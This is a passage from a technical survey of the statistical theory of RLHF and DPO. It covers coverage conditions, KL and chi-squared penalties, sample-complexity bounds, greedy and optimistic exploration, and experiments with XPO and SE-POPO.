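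Suppose the reference policy gives answers P, Q and R with probabilities 60%, 39% and 1%. Always answering Q has C = 2.6, and always answering R has C = 100. If Q is best, single-policy coverage is good but all-policy coverage is poor. A learner that maximises the fitted reward can then go wrong by overrating R, while a pessimistic learner is safe. If R is best, the data contain little information about it. Pessimism cannot make up for this, and only ensures that the learner does about as well as always answering Q.

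For long texts, even single-policy coverage is hard to satisfy if the aim is to find the one ideal response. If that response consists of 100 word fragments, each with probability one half under the reference policy, then C = 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, and a guarantee based on single-policy coverage is practically useless. The guarantee is informative when the aim is to match a policy that samples only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, because then C = 10.

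### Why the KL penalty is not pessimistic enough

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to do pessimism's job. To see what would be strong enough, let e(y) be the error in a reward model at output y, and suppose its root-mean-square error on outputs from π_ref is ε. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average of |e| under π = average of (π/π_ref)·|e| under π_ref ≤ √C(π) · ε.

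C(π) limits how much the error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Up to a constant, it is the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the same ratio, π/π_ref. If a policy always gives the same answer, and π_ref gives that answer with probability one in a million, C is a million while the KL divergence is 13.8.

Their illustration has one prompt and n labelled pairs. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) and a worthless filler answer otherwise. The learner knows that one rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may settle on the wrong one. The policies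 for that case work out as follows.

| Policy | Probability of the worthless rare answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.145 | 3% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.50 |

With β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy ends up far worse than the model it started from, because the exponential factor in the KL solution easily more than offsets a reference probability of one in 2,000. With the chi-squared term, the ratio π/π_ref grows only about as fast as 1/β.

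The KL penalty works in this problem if β is chosen well, as the third row shows. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate problem and prove that no β works there. They also show that adding an imitation term to DPO, a popular fix, can fail.

Their own algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which corresponds to charging for both divergences. If the class Π of policies it searches contains the best policy under this combined penalty, and with β suitably tuned, its gap to any policy π* is at most of order

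V e^(2R) √(C(π*) · log|Π| / n),

where R bounds the true reward and V bounds the reward gaps that the policies in Π imply. This is single-policy coverage without linear features. The right β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. A default choice of β makes the bound grow with C(π*) itself instead of its square root.

The bound still gives no useful guarantee for a real language model. With a billion weights stored in 16 bits each, log|Π| is about 11 billion, so n would have to be larger than that before the bound became informative. The factor e^(2R) is also large, at 22,000 when R is 5.

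### Two-stage RLHF and DPO

DPO treats β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward of y and fits the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood. DPO and two-stage RLHF maximise the same likelihood and return the same policy if two conditions hold: DPO searches exactly those policies that the available reward functions would lead to under the KL penalty, and both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly. The KL rows in the table above then apply to both. One method can need less data than the other only if at least one of these conditions fails.

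One possibility is that the reward is simpler than the policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied contextual bandits with a linear reward of d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. They assumed exact optimisation and data that cover the features well, and n again counts labelled pairs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they found:

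| | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Error from limited data | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Best choice of β | as small as possible | √(d_P/n) |
| Resulting error | √(d_R/n) | √(d_P/n) |
| Extra error if the best linear reward is off by up to ε | up to 2ε | at most 2ε, and may shrink with β |

The KL penalty itself also adds error to both methods, at most β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. A small β reduces this error, but DPO cannot use a very small one because its error from limited data grows with 1/β.

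If the reward has 10 features and the policy 1,000, DPO needs 100 times as many pairs for the same bound. Such a difference in feature counts is most plausible in tasks with many steps. In a maze, for example, the reward might depend only on reaching the exit, while the policy has to choose a direction at every junction. For this reason, Nika and colleagues extended their results to MDPs with deterministic transitions.

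DPO probably has no real advantage, even though its error appears to fall faster when β is fixed, like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For 100 features on each side and β = 0.1, its term is smaller once n passes 10,000. But when the features are the same and the limits on the weights don't bind, the two methods solve the same logistic regression and return the same policy at the same β, so either bound applies to both. Faster rates of this kind come from the KL penalty, which the next section covers.

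The last row of the table favours DPO. If the true reward is not linear, a linear reward model has an error that more labels can't remove. DPO skips the reward model, so its extra error can vanish as β shrinks with increasing n, provided its policies can stay close enough to the best penalised policy. Two-stage RLHF therefore does better when the reward is simple and correctly modelled, while DPO can do better when the reward model is wrong but the policy class is rich.

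The methods also differ in where they measure the KL penalty. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three outputs, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. In a simplified version, it produces each of these half the time and they are equally good. The data contain only these two outputs, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives them 45% each and the third output 10% therefore has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, even if the third output is terrible. But its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity.

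Two-stage RLHF avoids this particular failure because it computes the penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy being trained. Song and colleagues express this difference as two coverage conditions for contextual bandits. Global coverage bounds the ratio π/π_ref for all policies, and DPO has no guarantee without it. Local coverage bounds the ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy. It is enough for two-stage RLHF if the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, because the trained policy's divergence from the reference is then at most 2R′/β. In each case, the gap is at most on the order of the coverage constant times the root-mean-square reward error.

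Local coverage may be only slightly weaker in practice. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the allowed divergence is 20. A policy that always gives an answer to which the reference model assigns probability one in a million has a divergence of only 13.8, so the local constant is at least a million. A language model also gives nearly every response some positive probability, so the infinite penalty in the example becomes large but finite. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the best policy alone is not enough for two-stage RLHF, because the KL penalty is weak. The constructions of Huang and colleagues also suggest this.

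Experiments suggest that where one measures the penalty matters. Song and colleagues added a KL term to DPO, computed on unlabelled samples from the current policy, and trained models to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The divergence from the reference policy fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. The method's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO on the same task.

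The two papers also disagree, at least in emphasis, about a puzzling effect of DPO training, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable. If the data contain only mediocre responses and the features are informative, the probability may be moving to a better response that the learner has correctly inferred, as it could infer the value of D in the four-output example. In Huang and colleagues' example, the probability of every response in the data also falls, but it moves to the worthless rare answer. Whether a falling probability is a sign of failure therefore depends on whether the comparisons support the extrapolation.

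In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) separate errors that remain with unlimited data from those due to a finite sample. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, two-stage RLHF, DPO or an online version of DPO can perform best, depending on whether the reward class lacks the true reward, the policy class lacks the optimal policy, or both. For finite data, they construct a problem with a sparse true reward in which two-stage RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to recover an effective reward model. This fits the dimension argument of Nika and colleagues, since a separate reward model can take advantage of a reward that is simpler than the policy. However, the result covers only this construction and doesn't establish which method would work better on a given dataset.

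### Stability and easy problems

Most of these proofs bound the error in the reward and then derive its effect on the policy. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* instead uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the policy's penalised reward on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced and the policy is retrained. If this change is always small, performance on the training prompts reliably indicates performance on new ones, even if the learner never recovers the true weights.

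The result is the gap of order n^(−1/2) quoted earlier, where n is the number of prompts. The analysis assumes that the true reward of every response is available, so unlike the bounds above, the result implies nothing about how many human labels the reward model needs. The paper also extends the bound to ordinary training by gradient steps. For stochastic gradient ascent, the gap after T steps is of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), so with 1,000 prompts the first term falls to the size of the second only after about 10¹² steps.

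The paper also has a theorem that does recover the weights. The recovery is exact, which is possible only because the labels have no noise. The theorem requires the responses to vary in every direction of the feature space. For 10 features, with feature vectors and true weights of length at most 1 and the most even variation possible, it requires about 1.5 million prompts. The authors consider this kind of coverage unrealistic, so they turn to stability.

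Worst-case rates such as √(d/n) can also overstate the difficulty of easy problems. Suppose people compare two outputs n times and the learner picks the one that wins more often. If the better output wins each comparison with probability p > ½, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong choice to exp(−2n(p − ½)²), so the expected loss falls exponentially in n. For a reward gap of 1, p is about 0.73, and with 100 labels the chance of a wrong choice is at most about 1 in 40,000.

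The slower 1/√n rate describes problems whose gap is about 1/√n. With 10,000 labels and a gap of 0.01, the learner still picks the wrong output 31% of the time, though the wrong output is only 0.01 worse. An instance-dependent bound distinguishes the two cases by including the actual gaps. But it must use the number of labels that bear on the decision, rather than all n. In the four-output example, the gap between A and D is large, at 1.0, but the maximising policy's loss stays at 0.27 because only one of the n labels tests the feature on which the choice depends.

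## What the penalty for leaving the starting model changes

The √(d/n) bounds above limit how much average reward a policy loses, and keeping that loss to ε under them takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled pairs. RLHF with a KL penalty instead maximises the penalised objective J. For a gap of ε in J, the number of pairs needed can fall to the order of 1/ε. Papers on this subject usually write η for 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty.

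### Why a small reward error costs so little

Let π* be the policy that maximises J. By the identity given earlier, any other policy π scores lower than π* by exactly KL(π ‖ π*)/η. J therefore has one smooth peak, and close to a smooth peak the cost of a small step is proportional to the square of its length. An error in the reward model moves the policy by a step roughly proportional to the error. If e(y) is the error at output y and π̂ is the policy trained on the faulty rewards, then

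J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ (η/2) · the variance of e(y) over outputs y drawn from π*.

In the earlier example with rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, the best policy at η = 1 gives B 40.5% of the time. If the reward model estimates the difference as 0.9, the trained policy gives B 38.1% of the time. Average reward drops by 0.024, but the penalty also shrinks by 0.023 because the policy stays closer to the reference, so J drops by only 0.0012. An error a tenth as large would reduce J by about a hundredth as much.

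Without a penalty, the policy picks the output with the higher fitted reward. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the two fitted rewards can then cause a loss of almost 0.1, if it reverses the order of two outputs whose true rewards are nearly 0.1 apart. With the penalty, the same error causes a loss of at most 0.00125η, which is 0.0125 for η = 10. Above η = 80 this limit exceeds 0.1, and the penalty is too weak to help.

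The squared error of a reward fitted to n labels shrinks like 1/n, so the gap on J shrinks like η/n. Reducing the gap to ε therefore requires on the order of η/ε labels.

### A lower bound and a two-stage method

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that no method can beat this rate in general. For contextual bandits, with numerical ratings or with Bradley-Terry comparisons, every learner faces some problem on which it needs at least the order of

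min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N

labels to bring the gap on J down to ε. N is the number of reward functions it takes to approximate every function in the learner's class to within ε. With η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000, so the smaller one is a tenth of the usual requirement. For a class of a million reward functions, log N is 13.8, which makes the bound about 13,800 labelled pairs, up to a constant. The terms are equal at ε = 1/η, here 0.1, and the penalty saves nothing for a learner content with a larger gap than that.

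A lower bound only rules out better methods, so the same paper also gives a method that reaches the fast rate. It has two stages:

1. People compare m pairs of responses from the reference policy. The learner fits a reward model and computes the best penalised policy for it.
2. People compare n more pairs, now sampled with the help of this intermediate policy. The learner refits the reward model on all the data and computes the final policy.

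The first stage must be large enough to bring the reward error below 1/η at every response. The intermediate policy's probabilities then differ by at most a constant factor of e⁴ (about 55) from those of any policy relevant to the rest of the proof. Samples from the intermediate policy therefore cover the final policy well, even if the reference policy covered it poorly.

Ignoring log N and the reward scale, m is of order η²D² and n is of order η/ε. The coverage measure D² is the largest possible ratio of two reward functions' squared disagreement at one response to their average squared disagreement over the reference policy's responses. With η = 10, ε = 0.001 and D² = 50, the two stages need about 5,000 and 10,000 pairs. If D² multiplied η/ε instead, the total would be about 500,000. This saving requires the reference policy to cover every response well. Under the weaker local coverage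 condition of Song and colleagues, the paper's bound is of order Cη/ε, where C is the local coverage constant, so coverage again multiplies η/ε.

With comparison feedback, the bounds for both stages also include a factor of e^B, where B bounds the reward. This factor plays the same role as κ in the earlier bounds.

With a fixed dataset there is no second stage, and poor coverage does multiply the number of samples needed. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved a lower bound of min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C* · log N, where C* is the largest ratio of the best penalised policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. A pessimistic learner reaches the 1/ε rate if the data cover that single best policy.

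*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) settled the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for noisy numerical rewards and a finite list of S prompts with A responses each. The gap is of order ηSAC*/n or √(SAC*/n), whichever is smaller. With 10 prompts, 5 responses per prompt, C* = 4 and 20,000 ratings, the gap is about 0.01 at η = 1 and rises with η to about 0.1 at η = 10, where it levels off.

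### Greedy sampling

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that always acts on its current estimates may never retry the best option if unlucky early results make it look bad. The usual remedy is to add an exploration bonus for poorly tested options, but calculating the bonus takes a lot of computation when the reward class is large.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner under a KL penalty does not need the exploration bonus. For any reward function, the best policy under the penalty chooses randomly among responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it gives every response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. At η = 1, every response keeps at least about 37% of its reference probability, so the learner continues to try all of them.

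In each round of the algorithm, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a person compares them. The learner then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that maximises the penalised objective under that fit. If the class of reward functions is finite and contains the true one, the regret on J after T rounds is of order log T for fixed η. With a fixed dataset, the same greedy approach can reach a gap of ε using on the order of 1/ε labelled pairs.

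The original online bound also grew with the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed that factor with a short argument, which is simplest when the learner observes numerical rewards:

1. The loss on J in round t is at most η times the squared reward error, averaged over a policy "between" the current one and the best one.
2. Least squares keeps the total squared error over the policies of all t − 1 earlier rounds below a multiple of log(NT). Each of those policies gives every response at least e^(−2η) times the probability that the in-between policy gives it. The squared error under the in-between policy is therefore at most of order e^(2η) log(NT)/(t − 1).
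3. Summing 1/(t − 1) over T rounds gives about log T.

The regret is then of order η e^(2η) · log T · log(NT), and the same order has been proved for Bradley-Terry comparisons. The log T factor comes from the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about 7.5 for a thousand rounds and 14.4 for a million. It nearly doubles while √T grows 32-fold.

The regret in these theorems excludes the second response of each pair, which always comes from the fixed reference policy. In the example with A and B, the reference policy scores 0.095 below the optimum on J, so a million rounds would add about 95,000 to the regret if real users saw both responses. Logarithmic regret is a fair description only if the users whose experience counts don't see the comparisons.

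Going without a bonus adds a factor of e^(2η) to the bound on the number of pairs. By the offline theorem of Wu and colleagues, 6η e^(2η+1) · log(N/δ)/ε pairs are enough if they come from the reference policy, where N is the number of reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For N = 1 million, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is about 200,000 pairs at η = 1, 33 million at η = 3 and 130 trillion at η = 10. If the rewards span a range R instead of 1, ηR replaces η in the exponent. So a guarantee "of order 1/ε" can require far more data than an ordinary 1/ε² guarantee at any accuracy of practical interest.

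Optimistic methods do use a bonus, and their bound grows with η times the eluder dimension d, with no exponential factor. Wang and colleagues compare the two bounds and find that the greedy one is better when e^(2η) log T is below d. When T is a million, η must be below about 1 for d = 100 and below about 3.3 for d = 10,000. In their simulation with three prompts and three responses, greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η, but the optimistic method overtook it as η increased and the penalty weakened.

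### When total regret stays bounded

Even logarithmic regret grows without limit. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved that the total regret of greedy RLHF can stay below a fixed limit, but under a different measure of regret. This measure counts the reward lost by always giving the response with the highest fitted reward, although the policy that collects the comparisons remains random. A reward model that ranks the best response first therefore has zero regret, even if its other scores are wrong.

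The theorem assumes exact maximum likelihood fitting over a class of reward functions that contains the true reward. The class must be compact, which means roughly that, for any chosen accuracy, finitely many functions can approximate every function in it. Each function's rewards must vary continuously with the response. Under every function in the class, and for essentially every prompt, one response must also beat all others by at least a fixed margin, which is the same for all functions and prompts.

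Under these conditions, any reward function that picks a wrong response also fits the labels worse by a fixed amount on average. The chance that such a function still has the best fit falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the sum of these chances stays finite as labels accumulate. By the same reasoning, a fixed dataset from the reference policy needs on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons to reach a gap of ε. This extends the exponential rate for easy problems from two outputs to classes of reward functions.

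The margin is hard to accept for text, where a response and a copy with one comma moved should have nearly equal rewards. Kang argues that the theorem concerns differences large enough for users to notice. But the margin must hold for every function in the class, not just the true one, and many ordinary classes don't meet this requirement. If the weights of a linear reward can move continuously from favouring A to favouring B, some weights in between give A and B equal rewards. Kang acknowledges that the class fitted in the paper's own simulation contains a function that gives every response the same reward.

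In a simulation on a problem selected to have a clear best response, the cumulative regret levelled off after roughly 100 rounds for η of 1, 2 and 3, as predicted. The proven limit on regret is much looser. For pairwise comparisons it contains a factor of e^(8ηB), where B bounds the size of the rewards. With B = 1 and η = 3, that factor alone is about 26 billion.

### Other penalties

The KL divergence is an f-divergence, meaning that it averages f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's outputs for some convex function f. For the KL divergence, f(x) = x log x. The curvature of this function is 1/x, so it shrinks for outputs that the new policy makes much more likely. The chi-squared divergence is also an f-divergence, but it uses a multiple of (x − 1)², whose curvature is constant.

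For penalties whose curvature stays above a fixed level, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2025 that a learner with a fixed dataset needs only on the order of (η/ε) · log N samples, with no coverage factor and no pessimism. The result is less encouraging than it sounds, because coverage stops mattering only when the objective no longer rewards going where coverage is poor. Suppose a response has reward 1 and reference probability 0.1%, and everything else has reward 0. With η = 10, the best policy gives this response 96% of the time under a KL penalty, but only 1.1% of the time under a chi-squared penalty with f(x) = (x − 1)²/2.

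In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended the online results to a broad set of f-divergences. One of their two algorithms adds an exploration bonus and has regret of order log T. The other has no bonus and favours responses whose probability would change most if the reward estimate changed. Its gap is of order 1/T once T is large enough. The theory covers the KL divergence in both directions and the sum of KL and chi-squared that Huang and colleagues used. It does not cover chi-squared alone, because the best policy might then give some responses probability zero.

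Neither algorithm is plain greedy sampling, although greedy sampling was competitive in the same paper's simulations. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) does give a guarantee for greedy sampling with penalties other than KL. Its regret is polynomial in log T for any strongly convex penalty, if the features are diverse enough.

### Converting back to average reward

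If a developer values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, J is the right measure and the fast rates are a real saving. If the developer uses the penalty only to guard against errors in the reward model, what matters is average reward, and most of the saving disappears.

In the first example, an error of 0.1 in the reward difference lowered J by 0.0012 but average reward by 0.024. The loss on J is proportional to the square of the error, while the change in average reward is proportional to the error. After n labels, an unlucky training run can therefore fall short of the best penalised policy's average reward by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√n.

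The best penalised policy also earns less than the best policy without a penalty. Call the latter π°, and let C be the largest ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log C. Since π* maximises J,

reward of π* ≥ J(π*) ≥ J(π°) ≥ reward of π° − (log C)/η.

Choosing η = (log C)/ε keeps this loss below ε. For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that makes η about 690.

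A much smaller η is not enough in general. Suppose the best response has reference probability 1/1,000 and is better than the alternative by 0.02. At η = 345, the best penalised policy gives it exactly half the time and so loses 0.01, and any stronger penalty loses more. (If the response were better by 1, η = 11.5 would do, so the conversion is costly mainly when the differences in reward are small.)

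With η = 690 and ε = 0.01, the two terms in the lower bound are 69,000 and 10,000, so the smaller is now 1/ε², the rate without a penalty. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same conclusion for MDPs with known rewards, where the learner can sample the result of any action in any state. The number of sampled transitions is of order KH³/(ε · max(ε, β)), where K is the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective length of an episode. Approximating the unpenalised optimum requires β to be about ε/(H log A) for A actions and a uniform reference policy. This is below ε, so the order becomes KH³/ε².

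Online learning has the same limit. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a single prompt with K possible responses and numerical rewards. Over T rounds, the regret on J is of order ηK, up to logarithmic factors, until η reaches √(T/K), and of order √(KT) beyond that. With 10 responses and 100,000 rounds, the change occurs at η = 100. They also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on J may not have the best possible regret in plain reward.

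For greedy sampling, the conversion makes the guarantee useless. With η = (log C)/ε, the factor e^(2η) becomes C^(2/ε), which is 10⁶⁰⁰ in the example. The optimistic bounds contain no such factor, so it comes from greedy sampling, or the current analysis of it, rather than from the difficulty of the penalised problem. The probability ratio behind the factor is also a worst case. No policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of more than one over its reference probability, so if every response has a reference probability of at least 10%, the increase is at most tenfold, whatever η is. This limit helps when there is a short list of possible answers, but not with long texts, whose reference probabilities can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

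## Collecting new comparisons during training

In online RLHF, the learner alternates between updating its policy and asking people to compare new outputs. If the policy starts to favor a bad output, people compare that output with others, and their labels correct the mistake. In the earlier example with four outputs, one unlucky label made the learner choose A, the second-worst output, and more of the same data did not help. If people then compared A with C, they would choose C 71% of the time, and a few dozen labels would be enough for the learner to drop A.

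Collecting new comparisons works only for outputs that the policy produces. If the learner overrates an output, it soon collects evidence against it, but it may never test an output that the reference policy rarely produces.

### When the policy's own randomness is not enough

Suppose the reference policy gives answer B once in a million responses and answer A otherwise, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.05, the best penalised policy gives B 99.8% of the time. But if a learner draws both responses from the reference policy, B appears in only about one round in 500,000, and until then the learner compares A with itself.

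Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can happen to online DPO, which refits the DPO policy after each round and draws both of the next responses from it. For a bandit with two outputs, they construct a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum on J. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02, 134,000 for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. The result is consistent with the exponential factor in the bounds for greedy sampling, because a KL penalty keeps every output possible but can leave a good one extremely rare.

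### Optimism

The standard remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well. The policy earns a high reward if that function is right. Otherwise, it produces the outputs that the function overrates, and the new labels contradict the function.

Classical methods find the favourable function with confidence sets, which are as impractical for a neural network here as in pessimism. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid them with an algorithm called VPO, which changes the fitting step instead. In each round, VPO chooses the reward function r that maximises

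log-likelihood of the labels under r + α · J*(r).

Here J*(r) is the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The policy that reaches J*(r) then produces the next pair.

Adding 10 to every reward would increase the bonus by 10α without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring r to average zero over the responses of a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. Averaging the formula for the KL solution over those responses then gives

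J*(r) = −β · average of log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over y drawn from π_cal.

The bonus is therefore large when π_r makes the calibration responses less likely than the reference policy does. If the calibration policy always answers A, the bonus favours moving probability to B before anyone has compared the two. Reversing the sign of the bonus makes the method pessimistic, and Cen and colleagues use this version for fixed datasets.

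Xie and colleagues put the same idea directly into DPO. Their algorithm, XPO, minimises

DPO loss + α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ),

where ỹᵢ is a response that the reference policy gave in round i. Each comparison pairs one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, whereas VPO draws both from the current policy.

The XPO theorem covers contextual bandits and MDPs with deterministic transitions, including text generation. If total rewards lie between 0 and R, the gap on J after T labelled pairs is at most of order

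(R + V) e^(2R) √(C_cov · log|Π| / T),

up to logarithmic factors. V bounds the size of the rewards that the policies in the class Π imply, and Π must contain the best penalised policy. The coverability C_cov is the largest coverage ratio of any policy in Π, measured against the most favourable data distribution instead of the reference policy. In the example, data with equal shares of A and B would cover every policy with a ratio of at most 2, so C_cov is at most 2, although the ratio for the reference policy is a million. The starting model therefore doesn't have to produce good responses often, but it must give them some probability.

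VPO's theorem covers contextual bandits whose reward is linear in d features. If the weights have length at most B and π_cal is the reference policy, the regret on J is of order e^(2B + B/β) √(dT). For B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. With optimism alone, this bound still grows exponentially in 1/β.

In an experiment with ten possible responses and simulated comparisons, VPO's bonus slightly increased regret over the first 100 rounds but reduced it in the long run. Xie and colleagues report a preliminary language-model experiment in which XPO matched versions of DPO that lacked XPO's bonus, with significantly less preference data.

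### Weak opponents and the reward range

Because the XPO bound contains e^(2R), the number of pairs it requires grows at least as fast as e^(4R). That factor is 55 for R = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for R = 10. Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on R an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a learner can avoid this dependence by choosing better pairs to compare.

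Comparing strong answers with a weak one wastes labels. Suppose the reference policy's answer has reward 0 and the learner has found two answers with rewards of 8 and 9. They beat the reference answer 99.97% and 99.99% of the time. Telling them apart through these win rates takes about 43,000 labels for each, while comparing them directly takes about 20, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

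The exponential factor in earlier bounds comes from the same flat part of the logistic curve that made κ large. An algorithm that always compares its responses with the reference policy's, as XPO does, sees larger reward gaps as its policy improves, so each label gives it less information.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the opponent. Its inner routine, POPO, plays against a fixed comparison policy for T rounds. In place of J*(r), the bonus is the win rate that π_r would have against this opponent if r were the true reward. A win rate lies between 0 and 1 however large R is. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in win rate compared with the best policy is at most of order

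√(dT log N) + βT · KL(π* ‖ π_ref),

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and π* is the best policy without a penalty. (The printed value of α is the reciprocal, up to a constant, of the one the proof needs.)

To turn win rates back into rewards, the proof needs a reasonably strong opponent. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's and y′ the opponent's. If y is better than y′ by at most 1, then

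r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

If the two win rates differ by 0.05 or more, the right-hand side is at least R, and no loss in reward can exceed R. If they differ by less, all three rewards must be close together, and the logistic curve is steep when reward differences are small. For R = 10, a shortfall of 0.001 in win rate then means a loss of at most 0.2 in reward, compared with a bound of 22 from the earlier worst-case conversion.

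At the start, the reference policy may be too weak an opponent for this inequality to apply, but playing against it still helps. Suppose the best response is 10 better than the opponent's, so it almost always wins. A response whose win rate is within 0.05 of that wins at least about 95% of the time, so it is at least about 2.9 better than the opponent's. SE-POPO then makes the improved policy the next opponent and runs POPO again. The proof relies on an improvement of only 1 per interval, so it uses about R intervals, after which the opponent is within 1 of the best response on most prompts. The earlier trick of estimating a gap of 10 through intermediate outputs works for the same reason.

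The final theorem guarantees a suboptimality gap of ε in plain reward, without the penalty, after

order d R⁷ log N / ε²

labelled pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The error after the last interval is of order R³√(d log N/T), which makes T proportional to R⁶, and the number of intervals adds the seventh factor. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million. That is far below 2 × 10¹⁷ but still too large for the bound to say how many labels a real project needs.

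SE-POPO's theorem assumes little about the starting model. KL(π* ‖ π_ref) must be bounded, and β must shrink faster than 1/√T. For the earlier ideal response of 100 word fragments, whose coverage ratio was about 10³⁰, this divergence is only 69. The theorem assumes more about the labels, since the win probability itself must be linear in d features of the prompt and both responses. A linear reward with a logistic link does not generally satisfy this. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem by replacing d with a more general complexity measure, similar to the eluder dimension, but don't calculate it for linear rewards. For those rewards, the measure might grow with R, which could bring back the exponential dependence.

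### Testing SE-POPO on language models

The full bonus requires fresh responses from the policy during every update, which was too slow in practice, so Chen and colleagues dropped the part that depends on those responses. Their implementation maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus α times the average of σ(−β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))) over the opponent's responses y′. They prove that the two bonuses differ by at most an amount proportional to β, so the win-rate bound is almost unchanged.

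The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already learned from demonstrations. Training ran for three iterations, and a reward model, rather than people, supplied all the preference labels. The baselines were XPO and iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of comparisons before each update and has no exploration bonus.

| After three iterations | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
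|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same judge as in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same judge as in training | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, different judge, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a language model to judge answers. The starting model scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so most of the improvement came from online training in general and only a few points from the bonus. SE-POPO's lead over XPO under the training judge is well below one point, and the table doesn't include variation between runs. The lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is larger, but the team also used AlpacaEval to choose the weight of the bonus. SE-POPO had the best score on four of nine academic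 tests.

The experiment tests the bonus more than the choice of opponent, because the code drew both responses from the current policy for all three methods. It did not hold SE-POPO's opponent fixed for an interval or use the reference policy as XPO's opponent. For XPO and SE-POPO, the bonus had zero weight in the last iteration.

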